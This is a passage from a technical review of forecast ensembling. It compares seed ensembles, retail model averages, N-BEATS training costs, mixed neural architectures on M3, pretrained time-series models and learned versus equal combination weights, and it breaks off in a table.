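| Forecast | Average member | Mean of ten | Unlimited seeds (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, one layer | 54.06 | 53.90 | 53.88 |
| RNN, three layers | 53.97 | 53.71 | 53.68 |
| Repeat today's close | 53.16 | – | – |

Averaging ten networks cut the error by 0.3% for the LSTM and 0.5% for the RNN. Both ensembles did worse than simply repeating today's close, though not by a statistically significant margin. The best of the ten RNNs scored 53.24, which beat the ensemble but did not beat repeating today's close.

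The networks disagreed little. For the RNN, averaging lowered the mean squared error from about 2,913 to 2,885. By the ambiguity decomposition, the difference of 28 is the members' average squared distance from their mean forecast, so they typically differed from it by about 5 points, while their errors were about 54 points. This implies a correlation of about 0.99 between the members' errors. With errors this correlated, using more than ten seeds would barely improve the forecast.

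Sitaula and Opitz suggest that the gain may be small because the networks reached similar solutions, or because a series so close to a random walk leaves little room for improvement. Either would make the networks' errors highly correlated.

More seeds would probably have helped a less stable design. The RMSE of a single-layer RNN with 150 units had a standard deviation of 7.06 points across training runs, compared with 0.31 for the three-layer RNN. Sitaula and Opitz did not build an ensemble of the single-layer RNN.

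### Two to five models on retail sales

Zanotti (2025), in *The cost of ensembling*, measured both error and computing time on two retail collections. M5 holds 30,490 daily series of Walmart product sales, and VN1 holds 15,053 weekly series from online sellers. The study used ten global models, but only eight of them on M5. The ten included linear regression, several methods based on decision trees, and neural networks such as NBEATSx.

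Zanotti built eight ensembles, each taking the plain mean of its members' forecasts. Four combined the two, three, four or five most accurate models, and the other four combined the two to five fastest. Zanotti retrained the models every week during a one-year test period and measured error with the root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE), which resembles MASE but uses squared errors and takes a square root at the end. The table compares the ensembles of accurate models with the best single model on each collection.

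| Forecast | M5 error | M5 computing time (hours) | VN1 error | VN1 computing time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.739 | 4.3 | 1.554 | 16 |
| Two most accurate | 0.741 | 16.6 | 1.478 | 37 |
| Three most accurate | 0.741 | 19.8 | 1.523 | 58 |
| Four most accurate | 0.743 | 25.7 | 1.530 | 472 |
| Five most accurate | 0.748 | 30.6 | 1.550 | 481 |

On VN1, averaging two neural networks cut the error by 4.9% and took 2.3 times as long as the better of the two alone. On M5, no ensemble beat XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees, and the closest ensemble took almost four times as long. Zanotti's statement that ensembles of accurate models consistently outperformed individual ones is therefore true of most individual models, but not of XGBoost on M5.

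In both collections, the error rose as the ensemble grew from three to five members. Zanotti added the models in order of accuracy, so each new model was less accurate than those already in the ensemble. The result therefore does not show that averaging stops helping after two members. A third copy of the best network, trained with a new seed, might still have helped, but the study did not test that.

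One poorly chosen member can greatly increase an ensemble's computing time. The fourth model on VN1 was a random forest, which averages many decision trees and took nearly seven hours by itself. Adding it multiplied the computing time by eight and made the forecast slightly worse.

Zanotti picked the members by their errors on the test period, so a forecaster choosing in advance would probably have done somewhat worse. The best single model was also identified from test errors, so its score benefits from the same hindsight. The eight single models on M5 had an average error of 0.805, and the worst scored 0.926. All eight ensembles on M5 had lower errors than that average, so a forecaster who did not know beforehand that XGBoost would win could have expected a lower error from any of them than from a single model picked at random.

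Choosing members for speed worked less well. On M5, the error of the fast ensembles fell from 0.798 with two models to 0.750 with five, while computing time rose from 6.1 to 21.1 hours. XGBoost alone was faster and more accurate than any of these ensembles.

The published VN1 scores for the fast ensembles cannot be right as they stand. Based on the computing times, the fastest pair is linear regression and XGBoost, whose errors were 6.535 and 1.898. Because RMSSE is convex, the mean of their forecasts cannot have an error above 4.217, the average of the two, but Zanotti reports 5.694. The reported errors of the three larger fast ensembles are also above the average for their members. Either some of the scores are wrong or Zanotti averaged them over different series or dates, so the other VN1 results are also slightly in doubt.

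Retailers also need to know how uncertain a forecast is, so Zanotti scored the models' prediction ranges. On M5, an ensemble of the four most accurate models had an error 2% lower than XGBoost's on this measure. On VN1, the best single network did better than every ensemble.

### Retraining less often

A forecaster who retrains an ensemble every week has to train all its members each time. Zanotti found that retraining every two weeks instead cut the ensembles' computing time by about a third on M5 and nearly half on VN1, with little loss of accuracy in the point forecasts. On M5, the ensembles of accurate models stayed practically as accurate however rarely they were retrained. The fast ensembles became less accurate by under 2% on M5 and under 3% on VN1, even when they were trained only once for the whole year.

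Prediction ranges were more sensitive to how often the models were retrained. On M5 they grew steadily worse as retraining became rarer, by up to about 4% for the ensembles of accurate models. On VN1 they improved until retraining was about eight weeks apart, then got worse. Zanotti recommends monthly retraining as a compromise. Both collections were fairly stable over the test year, so a business whose demand shifts suddenly may need to retrain more often.

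The study also converts computing time into dollars for an imaginary retailer that sells 200,000 products in each of 5,000 stores and rents a cloud machine for $3.50 an hour. Based on the computing times for M5, the average ensemble would cost about $2.25 million with weekly retraining and about $500,000 without retraining. The ensemble without retraining is therefore cheaper than the average single model retrained weekly, which would cost roughly $700,000.

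These large sums come from scaling the costs up to a billion series. For the M5 data itself, the average ensemble used about 18 hours of computing, which costs $64 at the same rate, compared with $15 for XGBoost. For a company with tens of thousands of series, maintaining several models may well cost more than the computing.

The multiplication is also valid only if compute grows in proportion to the number of series, which may not be true for neural networks. Chatigny and colleagues trained their N-BEATS networks on the same number of batches for M4's 24,000 quarterly series as for its 48,000 monthly series. A larger collection may need longer training or bigger networks, but the increase is not necessarily proportional.

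### How long the N-BEATS ensemble takes to train

Published training times for N-BEATS appear to differ greatly. The original N-BEATS team reported that one network took 30 minutes to 2 hours to train. Chatigny and colleagues write that the full ensemble of 180 models took around 11,755 hours on one graphics processor (GPU), which would be 16 months in total, or 65 hours per model.

The unit is almost certainly a slip for minutes. Their own table of training times lists 11,755 minutes for a generic ensemble, and three other figures in the paper fit this reading:

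- At 11,755 minutes in all, each of the generic ensemble's 1,080 networks takes about 11 minutes, and Chatigny and colleagues give the average as 12.
- A smaller ensemble of 36 generic networks took 419 minutes, again about 12 minutes each.
- They estimate that 1,080 GPUs working at once could train the whole ensemble in 20 minutes.

The full generic ensemble therefore takes about 196 hours, or eight days, on one GPU.

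A smaller disagreement remains. At 30 minutes to 2 hours per network, 1,080 networks would take 540 to 2,160 hours, which is 3 to 11 times the 196 hours that Chatigny and colleagues measured. Faster hardware or different network settings could explain part of the gap, but neither team has published a comparison. The 196 hours should be divided by 1,080 networks because M4 requires 180 for each frequency. Dividing by only 180 gives 65 minutes per network, which wrongly suggests that the measurement fits the original range.

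The next table shows training time on one GPU and accuracy on M4. The times for the M4 winner and the runner-up, FFORMA, come from the competition's organisers, so comparisons with them are rough. "Parallel" refers to N-BEATS(P), a variant of N-BEATS that needs less compute.

| Forecast | Separate training runs | Hours | OWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic N-BEATS | 1,080 | 196 | 0.798 |
| Interpretable N-BEATS | 1,080 | 124 | 0.795 |
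| Mixed N-BEATS | 2,160 | 320 | 0.793 |
| Parallel generic | 180 | 88 | 0.799 |
| Parallel interpretable | 180 | 117 | 0.801 |
| Parallel mixed | 360 | 197 | 0.796 |
| Generic, six per frequency | 36 | 7.0 | 0.816 |
| Interpretable, six per frequency | 36 | 4.7 | 0.815 |
| Parallel generic, six per frequency | 6 | 1.7 | 0.820 |
| Parallel interpretable, six per frequency | 6 | 2.2 | 0.821 |
| M4 winner | – | 134 | 0.821 |
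| FFORMA | – | 768 | 0.838 |
| Theta method | – | 0.1 | 0.897 |

At Zanotti's rate of $3.50 an hour, the generic ensemble would cost about $700 to train and the mixed one about $1,100, if the cloud machine worked at the same speed. Theta takes about seven minutes for all 100,000 series. Whether reducing the OWA from 0.897 to 0.793 is worth a thousand dollars depends on the value of the decisions based on the forecasts.

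The networks can be trained in parallel, so a company with ten GPUs could train the generic ensemble in about 20 hours. Chatigny and colleagues estimate 35 hours, apparently because they assume every network takes 19 minutes, as the slowest one did. More GPUs shorten the wait but don't change the total computing time.

The trained ensemble also takes up 160 GB of storage, which can exceed 450 GB with training logs and saved intermediate versions. A company that produces new forecasts every day must run every member each time.

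### Training six lookback windows together

N-BEATS(P), the parallel variant that Chatigny and colleagues designed, reduces this cost by training the networks for all six lookback windows as one. Each block handles the windows in four steps:

1. It pads the shorter windows with zeros, so that all six inputs have the same length.
2. A separate first layer for each window turns its input into a list of numbers of a common size.
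3. All six lists pass through the same hidden layers, which hold most of the weights.
4. Separate output layers produce a backcast and a partial forecast for each window.

The training loss is the average of the losses for the six forecasts. One run therefore produces six members, so the recipe needs 180 runs for M4 instead of 1,080. Each frequency still has 180 forecasts to combine. The shared layers cut the number of weights, and therefore memory use, by a factor of about five.

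Chatigny and colleagues report that N-BEATS(P) halves the training time, but this holds only for the generic form, where training time fell by 55%. For the interpretable form it fell by 6%, or by 28% when they first divided each series by its maximum. They attribute the smaller reduction to the interpretable form's wider hidden layers, which keep the GPU busy even with a single network and leave less spare capacity for training several at once.

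Part of the 6% saving also comes from training on fewer batches, not from the parallel design. The yearly networks in N-BEATS(P) trained on 10,000 batches instead of 15,000, which reduces the total number of batches across the six frequencies by 8%. If every batch took the same time, this reduction alone would account for the whole saving.

Sharing weights limits how much members can differ. In the mixed ensemble, it raised the average correlation between members' absolute percentage errors from 0.84 to 0.88. OWA worsened by only 0.003, which a forecaster short of memory could easily accept.

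Using fewer members saves far more time than sharing weights. The smallest ensembles in the table have six networks per frequency, one for each lookback window, all trained with MAPE as the loss. The generic one took seven hours instead of 196 and still scored slightly better than the M4 winner. Its OWA was 2.3% higher than the full ensemble's, while the correlation formula with r = 0.85 predicts an increase of 1.4%.

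The choice of loss may explain the rest. Networks trained on MAPE tend to forecast low, and the small ensemble had no members trained on sMAPE or MASE to offset this. Six networks split across all three losses might have done better in the same seven hours, but Chatigny and colleagues did not test this.

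## Mixing different kinds of model

Adding copies of one network trained with different random seeds soon stops improving an ensemble, because the copies make similar errors. The errors of different types of network can differ more. Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods*, tested this by combining 200 networks of four types. On the M3 series, the combined forecast's error was 8% below the average of the four types and 3.5% below that of the best type. But some combinations of two types did worse than the better type alone, because the other type was too inaccurate.

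### Four types of network on the M3 series

All four designs come from GluonTS, a forecasting toolkit that Amazon developed:

- DeepAR is a recurrent network, like those in the S&P 500 experiment.
- The feed-forward network passes the lookback window through up to three ordinary hidden layers.
- The Transformer computes how much weight each past step should have in the forecast, a mechanism called attention.
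- WaveNet, which first served to generate audio, applies filters to values spaced further and further apart, so a few layers cover a long history.

The researchers used an automatic search to choose settings, such as the number of layers, separately for each type of network and data frequency. They then trained 50 networks of each type from different random starting weights and took the median forecast for each type. The mixed ensemble's forecast is the median of all 200 networks' forecasts. The table gives sMAPE and includes statistical methods for comparison.

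| Forecast | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 DeepAR | 15.42 | 9.00 | 13.64 | 4.13 | 12.71 |
| 50 feed-forward | 16.55 | 9.15 | 14.36 | 4.53 | 13.37 |
| 50 Transformer | 16.38 | 9.23 | 14.45 | 4.41 | 13.42 |
| 50 WaveNet | 18.36 | 13.62 | 13.84 | 5.53 | 13.96 |
| All 200 networks | 15.29 | 8.79 | 13.07 | 4.32 | 12.27 |
| ARIMA | 17.10 | 10.01 | 14.90 | 4.51 | 13.94 |
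| Exponential smoothing | 17.00 | 9.68 | 14.14 | 4.37 | 13.34 |
| Average of those two | 16.49 | 9.50 | 13.83 | 4.37 | 13.04 |
| Theta | 16.97 | 8.96 | 13.89 | 4.41 | 13.05 |

Three of the four types of network, each in an ensemble of fifty, scored worse than a plain average of ARIMA and exponential smoothing. All 200 networks combined beat that average by 5.9% and slightly beat the mixed N-BEATS ensemble, which scored 12.37. DeepAR alone did better than the full combination only on the small "other" group.

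The result held up when Makridakis and colleagues repeated the comparison with two test windows per series. The mixture scored 12.60, DeepAR 13.03 and the statistical average 13.50.

Mixing helped most when the model types were about equally accurate. On the 1,045 longest monthly series, the four types scored between 11.25 and 11.51, and the mixture scored 10.41, which is 7.5% lower than the best single type. This was about twice the gain on the full collection, where DeepAR was much more accurate than the other types.

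The gain over statistical methods also depended on how far ahead the forecasts reached:

| Forecast | Steps 1–6 | Steps 7–12 | Steps 13–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 DeepAR | 11.11 | 12.77 | 15.99 |
| 50 feed-forward | 11.95 | 12.98 | 16.82 |
| 50 Transformer | 11.75 | 13.32 | 17.05 |
| 50 WaveNet | 13.28 | 13.14 | 16.41 |
| All 200 networks | 10.95 | 12.03 | 15.36 |
| ARIMA | 12.00 | 13.55 | 18.50 |
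| Exponential smoothing | 11.65 | 13.12 | 17.18 |
| Average of those two | 11.43 | 12.75 | 16.80 |

At the first step, the mixture and the statistical average tied at 8.35. By the eighteenth step, the mixture was 10% better. Only monthly series have forecasts beyond the eighth step, so the columns cover different series, but the mixture also gained on the statistical average within the 1,045 monthly series, going from 8% worse at the first step to 8% better at the eighteenth.

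Makridakis and colleagues attribute the networks' advantage at long horizons to how each method is trained. Forecasting software normally fits ARIMA and exponential smoothing to minimise the error one step ahead, while these networks learn to forecast the whole horizon. To test this explanation, they fitted one version of exponential smoothing twice, first to minimise the one-step error and then the average error over 18 steps. The first fit was more accurate at short horizons and the second at long ones. Part of the networks' advantage may therefore come from the training target, which a statistical method could also use.

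### More types or just more networks?

The mixture had four times as many members as each single-type ensemble, and the study did not test 200 networks of one type. The correlation formula suggests that size explains little of the mixture's 3.5% advantage over the DeepAR ensemble. If the errors of DeepAR networks have a correlation of 0.85, going from 50 networks to 200 would lower the typical error by about 0.1%. Even at a correlation of 0.5, the reduction would be only 0.7%.

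Makridakis and colleagues also combined the types in pairs, and their scores allow a rough measurement of diversity. If two forecasts have typical errors a and b and their errors have correlation r, the squared error of their average is

$$\frac{a^2+b^2+2r\,ab}{4}$$

Putting the published scores into this formula and solving for r gives the last column of the table. The formula is for squared errors, so correlations calculated from sMAPE are approximate.

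| Pair | Better type alone | Pair | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAR and feed-forward | 12.71 | 12.25 | 0.76 |
| DeepAR and WaveNet | 12.71 | 12.39 | 0.73 |
| DeepAR and Transformer | 12.71 | 12.47 | 0.82 |
| Feed-forward and Transformer | 13.37 | 12.86 | 0.84 |
| Feed-forward and WaveNet | 13.37 | 12.98 | 0.80 |
| Transformer and WaveNet | 13.42 | 12.99 | 0.80 |

Over the whole collection, every pair beat the better of its two types by 2% to 4%. For the generic and interpretable N-BEATS ensembles on M3, the same calculation gives a correlation of 0.97, and mixing them improved on the better one by only 0.5%. Mixing two forms of one architecture evidently helps much less than mixing two different architectures.

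The gain also depended on which models were combined. DeepAR gained nearly twice as much from being combined with the feed-forward ensemble as with the Transformer ensemble. Those two ensembles were almost equally accurate on their own, so their individual accuracy would not have predicted the difference.

The best pair, DeepAR and the feed-forward network, did as well as all four types combined, at 12.25 against 12.27. But nobody knew beforehand which pair would be best, and the six pairs averaged 12.66. A forecaster with no information about the types would therefore have done better to combine all four than to pick two at random.

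An ensemble can also get its variety from models of a single type. *Multi-Objective Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (2022) compares statistical and neural methods, and DeepAR was one of the two most accurate single designs. It also reports that an ensemble of simple feed-forward networks with different settings was more accurate than DeepAR and produced its forecasts faster. Because the comparison is with one DeepAR model, it does not show whether varying the settings works as well as varying the architecture.

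### How weak a member can be

A less accurate model can still improve an ensemble if its errors are different enough. Suppose the better of two forecasts has a typical error of 1 and the weaker one k. By the formula above, their average beats the better forecast only if

$$r<\frac{3-k^2}{2k}$$

| Extra error of the weaker forecast | Averaging helps if the correlation is below |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 |
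| 10% | 0.81 |
| 25% | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 73% | 0 |

Forecasts of the same series rarely have errors with a correlation as low as 0.25, so a member with 50% more error will usually do harm in a pair. WaveNet was such a member on the quarterly series. Its sMAPE of 13.62 was 48% to 51% higher than those of the other types, and it made all three of its partners worse:

| Partner | Quarterly sMAPE alone | With WaveNet |
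|---|---|---|
| DeepAR | 9.00 | 9.18 |
| Transformer | 9.23 | 10.11 |
| Feed-forward | 9.15 | 10.20 |

Two of these pairs did worse than the Naive 2 benchmark, which scored 9.95. On monthly series, by contrast, WaveNet was the second most accurate type, and adding it to DeepAR cut the error from 13.64 to 13.09. Using WaveNet for monthly but not quarterly data would have made sense. A 50% gap is usually large enough to show up on validation data.

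WaveNet's quarterly forecasts harmed the ensemble of 200 less. WaveNet supplied only a quarter of the members, so the median could stay close to the other three types' forecasts, and the ensemble's error of 8.79 was lower than any single type's. Combining only DeepAR and the Transformer lowered the error further, to 8.60. In Zanotti's retail experiments, which used the mean, adding weaker models likewise raised the error.

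### The cost of the neural mixture and the statistical alternative

Training the 200 networks and forecasting the 1,045 monthly series took 20,680 minutes, or about 14 days. ARIMA and exponential smoothing together took 78 minutes. The search for good network settings had taken another 7,289 hours, or about ten months of computing.

| Forecast | Minutes for 1,045 monthly series | sMAPE on those series |
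|---|---|---|
| 50 DeepAR | 9,064 | 11.25 |
| 50 WaveNet | 8,872 | 11.51 |
| 50 Transformer | 1,374 | 11.36 |
| 50 feed-forward | 1,370 | 11.51 |
| All 200 networks | 20,680 | 10.41 |
| ARIMA | 44 | 11.98 |
| Exponential smoothing | 34 | 11.17 |
| Average of those two | 78 | 10.97 |

On these series, exponential smoothing alone took 34 minutes and was more accurate than every ensemble built from one type of model, the slowest of which took six days. Only the ensemble that mixed types beat the statistical average, by 5.1% in sMAPE and 2.3% in MASE.

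Makridakis and colleagues drew random subsets of the 200 networks and found that about 75 networks gave nearly the same accuracy in about a third of the computing time. Using only DeepAR and feed-forward networks would have halved the time.

Nixtla, which develops forecasting software, has argued that small statistical ensembles offer a better trade-off between accuracy and speed than large neural models. Its best-documented comparison is with the original Chronos, a network that Amazon trained on a large collection of series and released in March 2024. *A Statistical Ensemble of traditional methods is 10% more accurate* tests an ensemble of ARIMA, two kinds of exponential smoothing and a tuned version of Theta. Nixtla reports that the ensemble beat Chronos by 10% in MASE and 11% in sMAPE on more than 50,000 series, and ran five times as fast.

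The comparison is limited because about nine tenths of the series are M4's yearly and quarterly ones, and the test leaves out M4's monthly, weekly, daily and hourly data. The two systems also ran on different machines, the statistical ensemble on 96 processor cores and Chronos on a single graphics card, so "five times as fast" applies only to those set-ups. Amazon has since released the faster Chronos-Bolt models, in November 2024. According to *chronos forecasting*, the software's documentation, they are up to 250 times as fast as the originals and have 5% lower error. These gains would probably make Chronos faster than the statistical ensemble but close only about half of the gap in accuracy.

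Statistical methods come close to the accuracy of the 200-network mixture but do not match it. On the full M3 collection, the average of ARIMA and exponential smoothing had 6% more error than the mixture. The tuned Theta method in Nixtla's ensemble scored 12.90 alone, so combining it with the other three methods would have to cut its error by about 5% to match the mixture's 12.27. Averaging ARIMA with exponential smoothing improved on the better of the two by only 2%. A four-method statistical ensemble might plausibly have 2% to 4% more error than the neural mixture while using well under a hundredth of the computing. For most businesses that would be the better choice, unless they forecast many months ahead or a small reduction in error is worth a great deal.

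### Would pretrained models make different errors?

A forecaster can add a pretrained model to an ensemble with no computation beyond running it. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the available models differ.

*Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025) describes three families with different designs:

- Chronos, in its original form, scales each series and rounds every value to one of a fixed set of symbols. It then predicts the next symbol much as a language model predicts the next word.
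- Moirai, in its first versions, fills in hidden parts of a series. It joins several related series into one long input, uses different input layers for different frequencies and outputs a blend of probability distributions.
- TimesFM continues a series from left to right, basing each new part of the forecast on everything before it.

These choices can lead to different mistakes. For example, the symbols in the original Chronos cover a fixed range, so it cannot forecast a value far beyond that range even if the series is growing quickly. A model that outputs numbers directly does not have this limit. Designs also change between versions of the same model. The original Chronos has an encoder that reads the history and a decoder that produces the forecast, while Chronos-2 has only an encoder and can also use information from related series. Two versions from one family may therefore differ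 as much as two models from different families.

Models with different architectures still make some similar errors, because developers train them on many of the same public collections and every model misses the same unpredictable events. A difference in architecture is a reason to expect some diversity in the errors, but it doesn't show how much there is.

Benchmark scores offer indirect evidence. The table gives short-horizon errors on GIFT-Eval for some of the eight structural categories in *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (October 2026). Each error is divided by the error from repeating the value from one season earlier.

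| Model | Category 1 | Category 4 | Category 8 | Mean of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 3.0 | 0.598 | 0.698 | 0.577 | 0.626 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.647 | 0.711 | 0.577 | 0.644 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.613 | 0.743 | 0.591 | 0.662 |
| Moirai 2 | 0.638 | 0.794 | 0.722 | 0.720 |

Chronos-2 was second or tied for first in seven categories but last of the four models in category 1, so its strengths differ somewhat from those of the two TimesFM models. Still, the four models mostly had high errors in the same categories and low errors in the same categories, and every model had its lowest error in category 2.

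### The best pretrained model, or several together?

*Moirai 2.0* (2025) describes GIFT-Eval as a benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks from 55 datasets. Its main scores are MASE and CRPS. CRPS measures the accuracy of the whole range of outcomes a model predicts instead of a single number. The benchmark divides each score by the score of a forecast that repeats the previous season's values, then takes the geometric mean over the tasks so that no single dataset can dominate.

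The lead has changed quickly. In October 2025, Amazon described Chronos-2 as the best pretrained model on both GIFT-Eval and fev-bench, another collection of forecasting tasks. In November 2025, Moirai 2.0 ranked fifth among 30 pretrained models on MASE and sixth on CRPS. By October 2026, TimesFM 3.0 led in most categories of both benchmarks.

The models' errors differed more on longer forecasts. On GIFT-Eval's long horizons, TimesFM 3.0's error was between 63% and 84% of the seasonal repeat's across categories, while Moirai 2 did worse than the seasonal repeat in four of the eight categories. On a reduced version of fev-bench, TimesFM 3.0 and Moirai 2 had similar errors in one category, 0.79 and 0.81, but errors of about 0.25 and 0.76 in another.

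These figures cannot be compared with the M4 scores of the N-BEATS ensembles, because the OWA of 0.795 and the relative error of 0.63 come from different series and different benchmarks. Every good model has a low relative error on a collection with strong, regular patterns.

In one such comparison, Nixtla tested the original Chronos against an ensemble of older methods, and the ensemble won. Amazon Science's *Adapting language model architectures for time series forecasting* reports what looks like the opposite result. In an evaluation involving 42 datasets, Chronos did significantly better than statistical methods and specialised neural networks on data held out from its training sets. Both results can be true. Nixtla reports using entirely new datasets, and a pretrained model may do worse on those than on held-out data from datasets it trained on. Such a model can also beat each older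 method separately and still lose to their combination. Yearly and quarterly series, which are short and fairly smooth, also suit statistical methods. Neither result settles the matter for Chronos-2 or TimesFM 3.0, which are considerably more accurate than the first generation.

There is better evidence that combining pretrained models can help. In the TimeCopilot paper of 2025, the median of three such models' forecasts had the best overall score among GIFT-Eval's reproducible entries. *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) tested 33 ways of combining forecasts on 50 datasets and found that combining consistently improved accuracy, though learned weights produced the largest gains.

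Rankings of pretrained models often leave out such combinations. The November 2025 comparison in *Moirai 2.0* excluded models with further training on the task and systems in which an AI agent manages the forecasting. This makes the comparison between single models fairer, but it doesn't show whether the top model would beat a combination of the next three.

Whether a combination would now beat TimesFM 3.0 depends on the correlations between the models' errors, which the published scores do not reveal. The rule for weak members gives the thresholds for a plain average of two models, using the mean short-horizon errors above:

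| Model averaged with TimesFM 3.0 | Extra error | Averaging helps if the correlation is below |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 3% | 0.94 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 6% | 0.89 |
| Moirai 2 | 15% | 0.73 |

The errors of the four network types on M3 have correlations of 0.73 to 0.84. If pretrained models' errors are about as correlated, adding Chronos-2 or TimesFM 2.5 should help, but adding Moirai 2 probably would not. On very noisy series the correlations will be higher, and even Chronos-2 may not be worth adding.

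The possible gain is modest. Combining three equally accurate models would reduce error by 7% if their errors had a correlation of 0.8, but by only 1.7% at 0.95. Replacing an old model with its successor can help as much. TimesFM 3.0, for example, had 5.5% less error than TimesFM 2.5 on short horizons.

### Overlap between training and test data

A pretrained model may have been trained on some of its test data, because developers train on large collections of public series and benchmarks also use public series. A network that has memorised a test series will forecast it well even if it has learned nothing useful for forecasting new ones.

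The overlap is worst when the training data include the test values themselves. It is milder when a model is trained on the early part of a series and tested on the final part. Amazon Science separates Chronos's results of this milder kind from its results on datasets that were entirely new to the model.

Even an entirely new series may not test a pretrained model fairly. Training on one city's electricity use through 2020 gives a model indirect information about how that year's lockdowns affected electricity use everywhere, which a forecaster working in 2019 could not have had. ARIMA or N-BEATS, trained only on values before the forecast origin, lacks this information, so overlap between the training data and the test period tends to make pretrained models look better than they should against older ones.

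Overlap between training and test data can distort comparisons between single and combined pretrained models. If one member memorised the test data and the others did not, that member will appear to beat the combination, but its advantage would vanish on new data. A fairer test uses values recorded after the developers finished training, although this makes the test set shorter and smaller.

### Several models or several runs of one

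Another way to build an ensemble, which takes fewer resources, is to run one pretrained model many times. Some models produce forecasts by sampling, so each run gives a different forecast. In *Diversified Scaling Inference in Time Series Foundation Models*, Hua, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried up to 128 runs per forecast with Chronos, TimesFM, Moirai and Time-MoE. Two of their four datasets contained readings from electricity transformers, and the other two covered electricity use and road traffic.

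Plain resampling soon stopped helping. Hua and colleagues conclude that combining the runs mainly removes noise and adds little new information. Every run is a draw from the same predicted distribution, so as the number of runs grows, their median approaches the median of that distribution, which may be wrong. A model that outputs its median directly needs only one run to produce it.

Using too few samples can make a forecast less accurate. In Nixtla's comparison, each Chronos forecast was the median of 20 samples. If the samples were independent, normally distributed and as widely spread as the actual outcomes, using only 20 would raise the typical error by about 4%. This might account for part of the 10% gap between Chronos and the statistical ensemble.

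A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are, and repeated runs helped more when it was higher. At low temperature the runs were nearly identical, so extra ones made almost no difference. At high temperature, combining only a few runs gave poor forecasts, but the error fell quickly as more were added and often ended below the low-temperature error.

To get more variety, Hua and colleagues also altered the input before each run by adding noise, shifting the values, deleting some of them or inserting extra ones. Such changes can move a model's whole forecast, which resampling cannot do. But they damage the information in the history, so many of the runs will be worse than a run on the original input.

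The reported benefit depends heavily on how the runs are combined. One of the study's two methods takes the median. The other picks the run that turned out closest to the actual values, which a forecaster cannot do in advance. For the second method, Hua and colleagues derive the number of runs needed before altered inputs pay off. If an altered run has a low loss with probability ρ and a high loss otherwise, and an unaltered run has loss L₀, the threshold is

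$$N^*=\ln\left(\frac{L_{\text{high}}-L_{\text{low}}}{L_0-L_{\text{low}}}\right)\Big/\ln\left(\frac{1}{1-\rho}\right)$$

Suppose the loss on the original input is 1, and altering the input lowers it to 0.8 one time in ten but otherwise raises it to 1.5. Then N* is 11.9, so the best of 12 or more altered runs is expected to beat the original. But the median of those runs will usually be one of the bad forecasts or close to them, and may well be worse than the original. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that the median improves much less than the best run and can even get worse.

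Picking the best run afterwards rewards variation whether or not it is useful. If someone adds random noise to a forecast often enough, one of the results will be nearly perfect. Large gains on this measure show how much a model's forecasts can vary, but a forecaster should look only at the median forecast's score.

Multiple runs of one model are most like networks that differ only in their random seed, and combining them leaves the model's bias in place. Altering the input changes that bias but may not reduce it. Adding a second model with a different design and training history may partly offset it. Since several pretrained models are freely available, running three of them once each will usually be a better use of computing time than running one 128 times.

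## Equal weights against learned weights

A plain average gives every member the same weight, however inaccurate the member is. A forecaster can instead learn the weights from past errors. For decades this often gave worse forecasts than equal weights, which in theory should never happen. The main reason was that forecasters had too few past errors to estimate the weights well. In a 2025 experiment with tens of thousands of series and members of unequal quality, the best learned combinations beat a plain median by 2% to 6%.

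### The optimal weight for two forecasts

In *The Combination of Forecasts*, Bates and Granger (1969) combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, using weights based on each set's past errors. They found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set.

Suppose two unbiased forecasts have errors with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation r. If the first gets weight w and the second 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

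$$V(w)=w^2\sigma_1^2+(1-w)^2\sigma_2^2+2w(1-w)\,r\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the optimal weight and the lowest possible variance:

$$w^*=\frac{\sigma_2^2-r\sigma_1\sigma_2}{D},\qquad V(w^*)=\frac{\sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2(1-r^2)}{D},\qquad D=\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2r\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

D is the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. An earlier example had error variances of 1 and 4. The table shows the results for three correlations, and its last column uses weights that ignore the correlation.

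| Correlation (r) | Optimal weight on the better forecast | Variance with optimal weight | With equal weights | With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 1.45 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.75 | 1.12 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | 0.80 | 2.05 | 1.31 |

When r is above σ₁/σ₂, which is 0.5 here, the weaker forecast gets a negative weight. At r = 0.8, a stronger forecast of 100 and a weaker forecast of 106 combine to 98. The two errors usually have the same sign, and the weaker forecast's errors are about twice as large, so if the weaker forecast is higher, both are probably too high.

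The formula extends to any number of members. Wang and colleagues credit the extension to a 1974 paper by Newbold and Granger:

$$w^*=\frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}'\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}$$

Here Σ is the matrix of error variances and covariances, and **1** is a column of ones. A forecaster must estimate three variances and covariances for two members, 66 for 11 members and 16,290 for 180 members. If the variances are all equal and so are the correlations, the formula gives equal weights. Networks that differ only in their random seed nearly meet this condition, so there is almost nothing to learn about their weights.

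### The forecast combination puzzle

In practice, forecasters have to estimate the variances and correlations. The combined variance grows with the squared distance from the optimal weight:

$$V(w)=V(w^*)+D\,(w-w^*)^2$$

Estimating w amounts to a regression with one coefficient. With n independent past errors for each forecast, the last term averages about V(w\*)/n, whatever the correlation, so estimating the weight from 30 errors adds about 3% to the variance. With M members there are M − 1 weights to estimate, and the proportional increase in variance is roughly M − 1 times as large. For 11 members and 30 errors, the increase would be at least a third.

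Equal weights need no estimation, but they add D(½ − w\*)² to the variance. The next table shows how many past errors a forecaster needs before an estimated weight is expected to do better than equal weights, for two forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.8.

| Extra typical error of the weaker forecast | Optimal weight on the better forecast | Largest possible cut in typical error | Past errors needed to break even |
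|---|---|---|---|
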